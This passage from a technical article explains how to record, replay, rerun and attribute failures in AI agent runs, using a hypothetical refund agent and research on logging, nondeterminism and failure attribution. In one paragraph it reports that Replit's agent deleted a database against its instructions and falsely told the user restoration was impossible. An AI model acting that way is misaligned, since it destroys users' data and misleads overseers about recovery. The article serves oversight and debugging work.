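- a memory that lost the limits on its authority in consolidation;
- an approval used again after a rollback;
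- a rollback that left old data in the server's cache;
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted content.

They then compared how well different kinds of record revealed the faults and the steps that caused them.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Causal step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
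| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks, which need no model, missed only constraints lost through paraphrasing. Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the full record to see which mattered most. The share of causal steps found fell to 48.3% without the links between each piece of text and its source. It fell to 65.0% without approvals and cache identifiers, and to 83.3% without the comparisons before and after compaction or consolidation.

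These results support recording the extra fields, but the test favours logs that include them. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and several of the faults leave evidence mainly in fields that the other logs lack. The results don't measure how common such faults are in practice, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that live systems need wider testing. The overhead of the basic records is easier to judge. Writing one typically took 12 to 22 microseconds, or 82 for compaction, and used about 524 bytes. These times exclude the extra model call needed to check whether a paraphrased constraint survived.

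### Several agents in one system

Suppose a second agent at the shop manages stock and mistakenly changes the kettle's price to $184. Its log records the edit at 10:00:05. The refund agent's log records its lookup of the order at 10:00:04, apparently before the mistake. But if the stock agent's clock is two seconds fast, the edit happened at 10:00:03, before the lookup. Even with accurate clocks, the timestamps wouldn't show which price the refund agent read, because it might have read an older copy of the order after the edit.

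A shared trace identifier links the runs behind a single request, but the stock update and the refund began separately, so the logs need causal links to connect them. In Nakajima's software, an event can include a pointer to the event that triggered it, which lets a reader follow the chain backwards without relying on clocks.

Event a comes before event b in causal order if the same agent did a and then b, if b received something that a sent or wrote, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. If no chain runs in either direction, neither event could have influenced the other through the recorded channels.

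One way to keep track is a logical clock, a counter that each agent raises by one at every event and attaches to whatever it sends or writes. An agent that reads something sets its own counter to

max(own counter, counter received) + 1.

If the stock agent's edit is numbered 7 and the refund agent's counter is at 3, reading the edited order raises the refund agent's counter to 8, and the refund that follows is numbered 9. A cause always has a lower number than its effect, but a lower number does not prove a connection, because an unrelated agent may also have an event numbered 7. The shop should therefore store, with each version of an order, the event that wrote it, and log which version the refund agent read. These records prove that the agent received the wrong price, but they don't prove that the price caused the refund.

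The same logging should cover every place that several agents can write to, including places not intended for messages. In one 2026 incident, agents communicated through a shared package store. Sharing also makes changes harder to undo. If two agents edit the same order, restoring the values from before the first edit may erase the second. Guo and colleagues guarantee a consistent snapshot only if nobody else changes the data the agent uses.

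### Restoring a copy and undoing the damage

The shop cannot take a snapshot of the payment network, a courier's computers or the customer's bank account. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which compares checkpoint methods, notes that even tools that save a whole machine leave such things out. The shop can keep only its own side of the exchange: what it sent, what came back, the transaction number, and any status it read at the time. In a test, a stand-in for the payment service can return the saved replies. If the restarted agent makes a request that has no saved reply, an engineer has to invent one, and the test's conclusions then depend partly on it.

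To diagnose the mistake, an engineer restores the state in a separate copy that has no working credentials and no connection to the payment service. The engineer can then study the $184 refund in that copy. Undoing the harm requires changing the real system. For example, the shop might ask the customer to return the $136 overpayment, which would correct its accounts but not explain the mistake.

Replit's deleted database shows the same difference. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson says the company reversed the deletion using checkpoints. The checkpoints recovered the data but could not show why the agent had ignored its instructions. The agent had also told the user that restoration was impossible, so a team should test its recovery procedure in advance rather than rely on the agent's account of it. In the same article, an executive at the data-security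 company Rubrik warns that bank transfers and actions in systems outside a company's control are harder to reverse.

Guo and colleagues' software prepares an opposite action for each change to an outside service and applies these actions in reverse order when someone requests a rollback. It refuses any call that it cannot reverse. This approach added 1–3% to completion times in their tests on system and database administration, but the prototype handles only database operations. Refusing every irreversible call would block all refunds in the shop, because the agent cannot take money back from a customer's account.

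Repairs can also destroy evidence. If the shop restores its live system from the last snapshot, it may lose the files, notes and database entries that the agent has created since. It should first block the agent from acting further, then save a copy of the damaged state, and only then make repairs. It should log each repair as a separate event, so that nobody later mistakes it for something the agent did.

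## Replaying a run and rerunning the model

With the log and the surrounding state saved, an engineer at the shop can go through the $184 refund again, after deciding what to take from the record and what to run afresh. Playback takes every model output and tool result from the record and runs only the harness. Cut-point replay also runs a few chosen steps live, usually with new code. A live rerun calls the model again, which may produce a different output even if the request is identical.

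### How playback works

Playback has to match each request the harness makes now with the response it received in the original run. ActiveGraph, the software that Nakajima describes in *The Log is the Agent*, does this with hashes. For a model call, the hash covers the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's identifier, the tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it covers the tool's name and arguments. The procedure has five steps:

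1. During the original run, compute a hash of each request and store the response under it.
2. To play the run back, start the harness with the same first instruction and let it build its first request.
3. Compute the hash of that request and look it up in the record.
4. If the record contains the hash, give the harness the stored response and let it continue to its next request.
5. If the record doesn't contain the hash, either stop and report the mismatch, or send the request to the real model or tool.

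To replay the refund, the harness builds the context with the customer's message and receives the stored request to look up order 184. It then receives the stored order record and, later, the stored payment confirmation. The harness never contacts the payment service, so no money moves. If someone has changed even one word of the system prompt since the original run, the first hash won't match the stored one.

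Nakajima's list of what goes into the hash doesn't mention sampling settings, so a team should add them if a changed temperature ought to count as a changed request. Identical requests can also get different responses. An agent may check a payment twice with the same arguments and get "pending" the first time and "paid" the second. Both requests have the same hash, so the record must keep both responses and the replay must return them in order.

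Chronicle avoids the repetition problem by numbering the calls. The second status check gets the second stored status, whatever its arguments. If the harness makes more or fewer calls of one kind than in the original run, replay stops with an error. But Chawla and Koul acknowledge that calls can change places without causing this error, as long as the number of each kind stays the same. A safer approach combines the methods by finding the stored response by name and number, then comparing the hashes before serving it.

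ActiveGraph has two modes for handling a mismatch. In permissive mode, it serves every recorded response that matches and makes fresh calls for the rest, which it logs as part of a new run. In strict mode, it compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference, with an error that identifies the event. Code that reads the clock directly, for example, can pass in permissive mode but fails in strict mode.

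Permissive mode is useful in development because an engineer who changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run pays only for the model calls from step 150 onwards. Strict mode is better for investigations, because a permissive replay can finish with a mix of old and new outputs, and a reader could mistake a new answer for the one that caused the incident.

### What playback proves

If a strict playback finishes without a mismatch, the harness has made the same requests in the same order when given the same model outputs and tool results. The engineer can then use the playback to find out why the ordinary code behaved as it did, for example why the permission check let $184 through. ActiveGraph includes a demonstration that makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, all answered from stored responses. According to Nakajima, it takes less than thirty seconds and produces an identical log each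 time.

Playback never runs the model, so it can't show whether the model would write 184 again. The shop would get $184 every time it played the refund back, whether the model makes this mistake on half of such requests or on one in ten thousand. Nakajima makes the same distinction, claiming that an existing log will replay identically but not that a new run of the agent will match it.

Some products use "replay" to mean something much riskier, which is repeating the recorded tool calls on real systems. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records the tool calls from one successful run of a routine task and then repeats them this way, without the model. This suits a job such as logging the weather every half hour, and it cut monthly token use by at least 93% in the paper's tests. Replaying the kettle run this way would pay the customer again. Before relying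 on a replay feature, a team should find out whether it sends tool calls to real systems.

### Changing one step

Cut-point replay can test a repair on the exact request that caused an incident. In one of Chronicle's six incidents, a trading agent receives a request to sell about $1,000 of a stock. The order tool treats the dollar amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, instead of about five.

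In the run, the model requests the order, the tool places it, and the model writes a reply. To repair the tool, an engineer adds a check that blocks orders above a certain value. The test replays the first model output from the record, so the tool receives the same request as in the incident. It then runs the new tool code and the second model call live. An assertion (a line of code stating what must be true) checks that the tool refused the order. The old tool fails this test and the repaired one passes.

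If the second model output also came from the record, the agent would report a sale that the new tool had just rejected. Chronicle allows this because it saves a model call. It does no harm when the assertion checks only the tool, but it would mislead anyone who read the reply. A stored response is reliable only while the request that produced it stays the same, so the steps after a change usually have to run live too.

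Chawla and Koul's cut-point tests distinguished the faulty tools from the repaired ones in all six incidents. Fully recorded tests could not do this because they never run the tool. The cut-point tests also passed a harmless edit in each incident and 30 unrelated wording changes.

To find out whether the tests would catch other faults, they made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". A change counted as caught if a test gave a different verdict on the changed tool than on the repaired one. Cut-point tests caught 51 of the 192 changes, and the fully recorded tests caught none.

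None of the 141 survivors let the recorded unsafe action through. For 110 of them, the change didn't affect how the tool handled the recorded request, so no test based on that recording could have caught it. The other 31 changed only details that the assertion ignored, such as a status label. Still, the survivors show how little a single incident covers. If the engineer mistakenly set the trade limit at $150,000, the test would pass because the recorded trade was worth $190,000. The team should add tests with other amounts, particularly ones close to the intended limit.

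Recording took a median of 23 microseconds per call, which is 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call. With a small real model, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording on and 3,045 milliseconds with it off, a difference well within the normal variation between calls.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Chawla and Koul simulated the models, and they wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together. Each incident has three steps, with no loops, retries or second agent. Chronicle can't yet record tool calls that run in parallel, so it can't handle a refund agent that looks up two orders at once. It also relies on developers to mark every call that should come from the record, and any call they miss runs live during replay.

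### Keeping live steps away from real systems

The test for the trading incident has to fail on the old tool, which sells 1,000 shares. If the tool were connected to a real broker, the test would repeat the $190,000 sale. Chawla and Koul intend these tests to run after every code change, so the sale could happen several times a day. Another of their incidents involves deleting a production file. They therefore advise running destructive tools in a sandbox.

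For the trading agent, the sandbox needs a simulated broker that accepts orders, lists them and returns realistic replies. It also needs the stock's price from the day of the incident. At today's price, the same order might fall below the limit, and the test would fail for a reason unrelated to the repair.

A replay in permissive mode sends any request missing from the record to the real system, even if nobody has set a step to run live. These replays should also run in the isolated copy described earlier, which has no working credentials. If the model has to run, the only outgoing connection should be to its provider. A tool call missing from the record will then produce an error instead of, for example, a second refund.

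### Why the same request gets a different answer

Many engineers expect a model to repeat itself at temperature zero. At each step of writing, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature T determines how the server turns these scores into probabilities. For token i with score yᵢ, the probability is

P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. At T = 1, the server picks the first token 52% of the time. At T = 0.1 it does so 73% of the time, and at T = 0.01 almost always. At zero, the server simply takes the token with the highest score, so no random choice remains.

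The scores themselves can still change. Computers store most of these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4. Adding from left to right gives 1230, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the first pair and the last pair separately gives 1230 and 8, which sum to 1238 and round to 1240. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference like this can change which one the model writes.

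The order of the additions changes mainly because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor divides up each sum. It might split a sum between two units when the batch is small and leave it whole when the batch is large. The refund agent's request could therefore get a different answer at a busy time of day than at a quiet one. A common explanation is that the processor does many additions at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He showed that this is mostly wrong in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), where he repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got an identical result every time.

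The Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the Lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

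A single different token usually changes the text that follows. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The paired outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched for long. In an agent run, the changed text also enters the next context and may lead to a different tool call and result. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that conversations remained highly unreliable at temperature zero, and attributed this to small differences that build up over tokens and turns.

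The result of a rerun also depends on the hardware and software. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different types of processor, even if each type gives the same result every time. A provider that moves a model to new machines may therefore change some of the model's answers without changing the model itself.

### How often answers change

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

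Exact wording varied much more than the final answers. On a set of navigation questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but identical text for only 46%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for half of the questions and identical text for none. It therefore makes sense for an engineer rerunning the refund agent to compare the tool calls and their arguments first, because the model may explain a $48 refund differently in each run and still request the same amount.

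The five models are now old, and the researchers did not control the servers that ran them. When they ran the smallest one, Llama 3 8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output was identical on every run, which fits the Lab's explanation.

Newer models may offer less control. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In that study, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three identical runs. Its overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. An agent's average performance can therefore be stable even when individual decisions change between runs.

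### Making the model repeat itself

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now have modes that aim to remove the effect of batching. SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request, which could let an engineer reproduce a randomly sampled output even at a temperature above zero.

These modes don't yet work in every case. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs in September 2026 by comparing the model's complete list of scores for the next token. One test ran a prompt alone and in batches of different sizes. Another compared the scores the model produced while writing a text with those it produced when given the same text as input. They also tested Vosti, their own serving program.

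| Program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, batch test | Llama 3.1 8B, written or received | Gemma 3 4B, batch test | Gemma 3 4B, written or received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 match | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FlashAttention 3) | 296 | 384 | 193 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (Triton) | 296 | 384 | 242 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic (FlashAttention 3) | 296 | 384 | 206 | 5 |
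| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | 296 | 3 | 256 | 3 |
| Vosti | 296 | 384 | 296 | 384 |

FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative sets of routines for part of the calculation. The comparison between written and received text matters for agents because, if an engineer restarts a run at step 40, the model receives everything it wrote in the first 39 steps as input. In the original run, the server may still have been holding results from when the model wrote that text. A mismatch between those results and the recalculated ones doesn't necessarily change the output, because the highest-scoring token may still be the same. But a team should test its own model and settings before it relies on a mode's name.

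Exact repetition also slows the server down, though the published figures vary widely:

- The Lab's first version took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42.
- In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's mode was 34% slower on average. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.
- Gond and colleagues found that adding one request that needed exact repetition to ten ordinary ones cut the output of the whole batch from a possible 931 tokens per second to 415.
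- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM's mode on larger models.

Newer methods reduce the overhead in different ways. LLM-42 generates text at full speed and then checks it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Only requests that need exact repetition go through the check, so the shop could use it only for refund decisions.

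CoRun processes each new prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it works well only when the server has many requests to process. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as that vLLM mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

All of these guarantees have limits. CoRun's guarantee holds when batching changes, but not when the hardware, the versions of the routines, the number format or the division of the model between processors changes. To repeat a run exactly, a team would have to record all four and be able to restore them. vLLM's *batch invariance* page describes the feature as still under active development. A shop that uses a commercial provider's model can't switch on any of these modes itself, because the provider runs the servers.

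Exact repetition is still useful for serious incidents. If a rerun reproduces the $184 request token for token, the saved context and settings are very probably complete. But an exact match doesn't show how often the mistake happens, because the same request with the same seed would give $184 every time, even if every other seed gave $48.

### Models that change or disappear

A rerun also depends on the provider still offering the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the services. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers inferred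 the changes from shifts in the models' token probabilities, so some may have come from new hardware or software rather than a different model, but either can affect a rerun.

That method needs token probabilities, which many services don't provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that needs only the output text. It uses prompts whose answers can visibly change after a tiny change to the model, and the researchers demonstrated it on 131 services. The shop could send a few of these prompts every day and store the answers with its logs. If the answers changed between the refund and the rerun, the engineer would know that the rerun had tested a different system.

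Providers eventually retire old models. The shop can then no longer call the version named in the log, so it can never rerun the incident live again. A successor model may handle the kettle request correctly, but that wouldn't show why the old one failed. Playback still works, and so does cut-point replay when the live steps contain only ordinary code.

The shop should therefore note each model's retirement date and, before that date, do any reruns it may need. If it plans to keep its logs for two years and the model has six months left, it will still have the logs after it can no longer rerun the model. An organisation that needs reruns for longer can use an open-weight model and keep a copy of the weights and the serving software.

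### How many reruns are enough

Small differences add up over a long run. Suppose each step repeats exactly with probability 0.99, provided that all the steps before it have done so. The chance that a run of 100 steps repeats from beginning to end is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

The chance is 97% for the three-step kettle run but 13% for a run of 200 steps. Half of all reruns would diverge within the first 69 steps. To repeat a 100-step run 95% of the time, each step would have to repeat about 99.95% of the time. An engineer who wants to study step 80 should therefore load the recorded context for that step instead of rerunning from the beginning.

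Rare failures create a different problem. Suppose the agent requests the wrong amount in 2% of reruns. The chance that n independent reruns all go well is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

which means 149 reruns. A rough rule is to divide 3 by the failure rate. A failure that occurs 10% of the time needs 29 reruns, and one that occurs 0.1% of the time needs 2,995.

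An engineer who reruns the refund twenty times and sees no mistake has learned little, because an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 67% chance of getting through twenty reruns without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to testing a repair. If the agent used to fail 2% of the time and a new prompt made no difference, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 149 reruns.

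The number of tokens needed depends on where the reruns start. In the 100-step run used earlier to estimate storage, the contexts totaled 10.9 million tokens, so 149 complete reruns would send about 1.6 billion tokens to the model. If the engineer already knows that the mistake happened at step 40, they can rerun only that step. Its context is 88,000 tokens long, so 149 reruns would send about 13 million tokens.

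Complete reruns measure how often the agent makes the mistake on this task, while reruns from step 40 measure how often it does so once it has reached that exact context. The second rate may be much higher if something unusual happened before step 40. The shop needs the first rate to estimate its losses and the second to decide whether this context is worth investigating.

The calculation also assumes that the reruns are independent, which may not hold at temperature zero. On a quiet test server, all 149 reruns might run in batches of the same size and give the same answer, while the busy production server occasionally gives another. The reruns should therefore use the original settings under a realistic load. If the server always returns the same output for identical requests and the original run used a temperature above zero, each rerun also needs a different seed. Even with independent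 reruns, an engineer would need 373 for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer wording in the Feynman experiment, which appeared in 0.8% of the answers.

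## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Live reruns can show how often a model makes a mistake at a given step, but an engineer first has to know which step to rerun. Suppose the shop's refund agent handles a longer complaint in a run of 30 steps. At step 9 it looks up order 184 and reads that the kettle cost $48. At step 14 it writes a list of remaining tasks that includes "refund 184". It spends the next eleven steps on the customer's other questions, and at step 26 it requests a refund of $184.

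The mistake becomes visible at step 26, when the money moves, but that step only carries out an item on the list. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a bad decision early in a run may not show its effects until many steps later.

### The decisive step

Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define its target as a decisive error. Take a failed run τ, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The steps before t stay as they were, and the later steps follow correctly from the correction. Step t is decisive if

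τ fails and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds.

Several steps can meet this condition. The refund would have been right if the agent had written "$48" on its list at step 14, compared the list with the order record at step 20, or entered 48 in the request at step 26. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive step, here step 14. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, chooses the latest step at which a new decision could still rescue the run, which may be step 26. An incident report should state which rule it follows, because the earliest step is where the error entered and the latest is where a check could still have stopped it.

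A run can fail even when the agent made no mistake. A broken dependency, a wrong permission or an outdated test can make a correct action look wrong, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling these out first.

### Reading the trace

Most often, a person or a model finds the step where a run went wrong by reading the trace. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to measure how well models do this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web searches or files. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

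In the tests, a model read each log in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct on average. Reading step by step worked best for naming the step, but only 14.2% of answers were correct. On the shorter runs, a model that read the whole log did worse than random guessing at naming the step. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

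*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with a broader task, in which a model must find every error in a trace and classify it, for example as an invented fact, a badly chosen tool or a failed request to a service. Four annotators found 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that searched for information or fixed software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when both the place and the type of error had to be right.

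The traces in TRAIL contain 5.7 errors on average, and 29% of the recorded operations have at least one. The researchers encouraged some of these errors by giving the coding agent extra constraints. Even so, a reader who finds a real mistake may not have found the cause of the failure, because most runs contain more than one mistake and the agent may have recovered from some of them.

Trace readers have improved since these benchmarks appeared. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has a model propose a step and then repeatedly check its own reasoning. In the paper's January 2026 version, this method identifies the labelled step in 51.6% of Who&When's shorter runs and 27.6% of its longer ones, up from previous bests of 38.1% and 18.2%. The 14% figure that many later papers quote therefore understates what trace reading can do.

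Small changes to the log also help. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added a reminder of the annotators' guidance, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the longer runs from 6% to 24%. The reader also needs to see what each agent received. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% on another benchmark, TraceElephant, when readers had the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs.

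### How reliable the labels are

A score on Who&When measures agreement with people who also worked from logs. Nobody reran the agents to check whether correcting the labelled step would have saved the run. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the labels and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of those 14 runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, one agent gave a poor instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels the reviewers considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones.

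A later benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the problem by creating failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each labelled with the error that changed its outcome. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves, so a good score on these runs may not carry over to a real incident.

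### Changing a step and running on

Intervention is a direct test of a suspected step. The engineer edits the step, reruns the agent from there, and checks whether the outcome changes. The cut-point tests of Chawla and Koul use the same mechanism, but to check whether a repair works rather than to find the cause.

DoVer, which Ma and colleagues developed at Microsoft, divides a run into separate attempts and uses a model to guess which step in each was faulty. It turns each guess into an edit to the plan or to an instruction from the coordinating agent, then loads the checkpoint for that step and reruns the agents three times. On web and file tasks, 18% to 28% of the reruns succeeded, and on mathematics problems 49% did. For comparison, the researchers let the model criticise and revise its final answer on 26 of the failed tasks, but it still failed all of them.

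DoVer counts a guess as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two reruns but make little progress. In one refuted case, the trace reader blamed an agent for failing to find a file that it had already opened. On the two harder sets of tasks, about 60% of the guesses were inconclusive, usually because the agents did not carry out the edit. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page, but had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits of the same kind solved three previously inconclusive cases.

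*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the rerun to improve the diagnosis. A model picks a suspect step and writes a repair for it, and the agent continues from that step with the repair. If the repaired run succeeds, the model compares it with the failed run and revises its diagnosis. On four benchmarks, this method located errors more accurately than others that used the same model to read the traces. The gains were largest on traces of structured tool calls.

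Shah's Causal Agent Replay looks for the faulty step without requiring the engineer to suspect one or supply a repair. In its basic test, it returns to a step, lets the same model decide again, and runs the rest of the task live. It does this many times for each step and compares how often the run fails. Rerunning from an early, harmless step can appear to help, because the model also remakes every later decision, including the one that caused the failure. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which rerunning still makes a clear difference. The test misses a mistake that the model makes every time, since rerunning then changes nothing. To find such a mistake, the engineer would have to edit what the model read, which the software also allows.

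| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the record | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | Plans and instructions from the coordinating agent | Each model's earlier messages, browsing history, and a checkpoint at every step | 432 edited attempts on web, file and mathematics tasks |
| REFLECT | Adds a repair message at the suspected step | The conversation up to that step, and the state around the agent | Four benchmarks |
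| Causal Agent Replay | Redraws a decision, or replaces an action, a tool result, the context or the model | The system prompt, tool definitions and full message history at every step, and tools that are safe to rerun | Synthetic runs with a known cause |

These methods all need more than a readable trace. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because they could not restore the agents from messages alone, so they reran the tasks to collect new failures with checkpoints. Adding checkpoints to two agent frameworks took considerable engineering work.

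### Three of twenty against sixteen of twenty

Suppose an engineer suspects the list at step 14. She restores the state from just before that step and reruns the rest 20 times with the original list, which the harness serves from the record, and 20 times with an edited list that reads "refund $48 for the kettle". Everything from step 15 onwards runs live, with a simulated payment service, and a run succeeds if the agent refunds $48. The agent succeeds in 3 of the 20 reruns with the original list and 16 of the 20 with the edited list.

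| List at step 14 | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Edited | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |

The difference is 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 80. If the edit had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments. The engineer can conclude that the edited list makes a correct refund much more likely from this point in this run.

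She can't conclude that step 14 made the failure inevitable, because the agent recovered in three reruns with the original list. The result also doesn't rule out other decisive steps, since a reminder to check the amount at step 20 might work just as well. The four failures with the edited list suggest that something later in the run can still go wrong.

The reruns with the original list are essential. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method, ReplayRCA, with a similar control that restores the state and repeats the original action. DoVer instead compares its edited reruns with the original failure, so a lucky success can look like evidence that the edited step caused the failure. If an agent would succeed in 15% of reruns without the edit, and the edit has no effect, there is still a 6% chance that the agent succeeds in at least two of three edited reruns. If it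 would succeed in 30%, the chance is 22%.

The risk is greater under the rule in *CausalFlow* (2026), which holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. With five useless replacements and a 15% success rate, the chance of blaming an innocent step is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

### If the edit supplied new information

The edited list removed a mistake and also gave the agent the figure $48. If the order record at step 9 showed that price, the agent already had it and used the wrong number. But if the harness had cut the record short and the price never reached the model, the edit supplied a fact the agent lacked, and 16 successes in 20 would not show that it had reasoned badly at step 14. The shop might then rewrite its instructions about making lists when it should have repaired the lookup.

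The saved context shows whether the price was there, and a third set of reruns can test whether the agent could use it. For this set, the engineer changes the list to say "refund the price of the kettle on order 184", which removes the wrong number without giving the right one. If about 15 of 20 reruns succeed, the agent could find the price, and the wording of the original list was probably at fault. If only 4 succeed, the earlier reruns with the corrected list succeeded mainly because it gave the agent the right price. The engineer should also check whether the agent looked up the order again in these reruns, since a second lookup would supply the price too.

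Other controls test whether any interruption would have helped. REFLECT includes reruns with a placebo message and reruns with the repair at the wrong step (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*). If a neutral message such as "continue with the next item" raised the success rate from 15% to 60%, the content of the edit would explain little. A repair that works at another step is harder to interpret, because the run may have several decisive steps.

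### When two steps fail together

Editing one step at a time can also mislead when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the refund fails only if the agent writes a bad list at step 14 and also skips a check at step 20, and each mistake happens independently 30% of the time. With both steps kept as they were, the refund always fails. Redrawing either step lowers the failure rate to 30%, and redrawing both lowers it to 9%. Each step alone seems to account for 70 percentage points of the failure rate, or 140 in total, but redrawing both lowers the rate by only 91 points.

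Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be considered. With both steps redrawn, the failure rate is 9%. Restoring the bad list first raises the rate by 21 points, to 30%. Restoring the list after the skipped check has already been restored raises it by 70 points, to 100%. The list's average contribution is therefore 45.5 points. The same calculation gives 45.5 points for the check, and the two add up to the total increase of 91 points.

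In a synthetic test where the correct total was also 0.91, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps involved and about zero for a third. This confirms the calculation works when the cause is known. Shah did not test it on real agent failures, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the run.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

All these comparisons assume that the restored state behaves like the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined the published intervention methods and found none that reported measuring this. They then tested their own snapshots in an environment where tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. The snapshots had identical hashes, but the restored run differed from the live one in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

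The snapshots left out the position of the random number generator, so the restored tools failed at different moments than in the live run. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Once the snapshots included the generator's position, all 24 states matched the live run. None of the mismatches changed the final grade in these tests, which did not measure the effect on a real model.

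Even with a flaw like this, if both sets of reruns in the refund experiment start from the same restored copy, the difference between 3 and 16 still shows the effect of the edit in that copy. But the copy may differ from the situation that led to the real refund, so the result may not explain that refund. The engineer should therefore first continue the run without any edit and check that the environment responds as it did in the record.

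### Whether the trace alone is enough

Reruns use many tokens. At the growth rate used earlier to estimate storage, one rerun from step 15 to step 30 sends about 850,000 tokens to the model, and the 40 reruns above send 34 million. Testing every step of the run in the same way would take about 860 million tokens, compared with about 70,000 to read the whole trace once.

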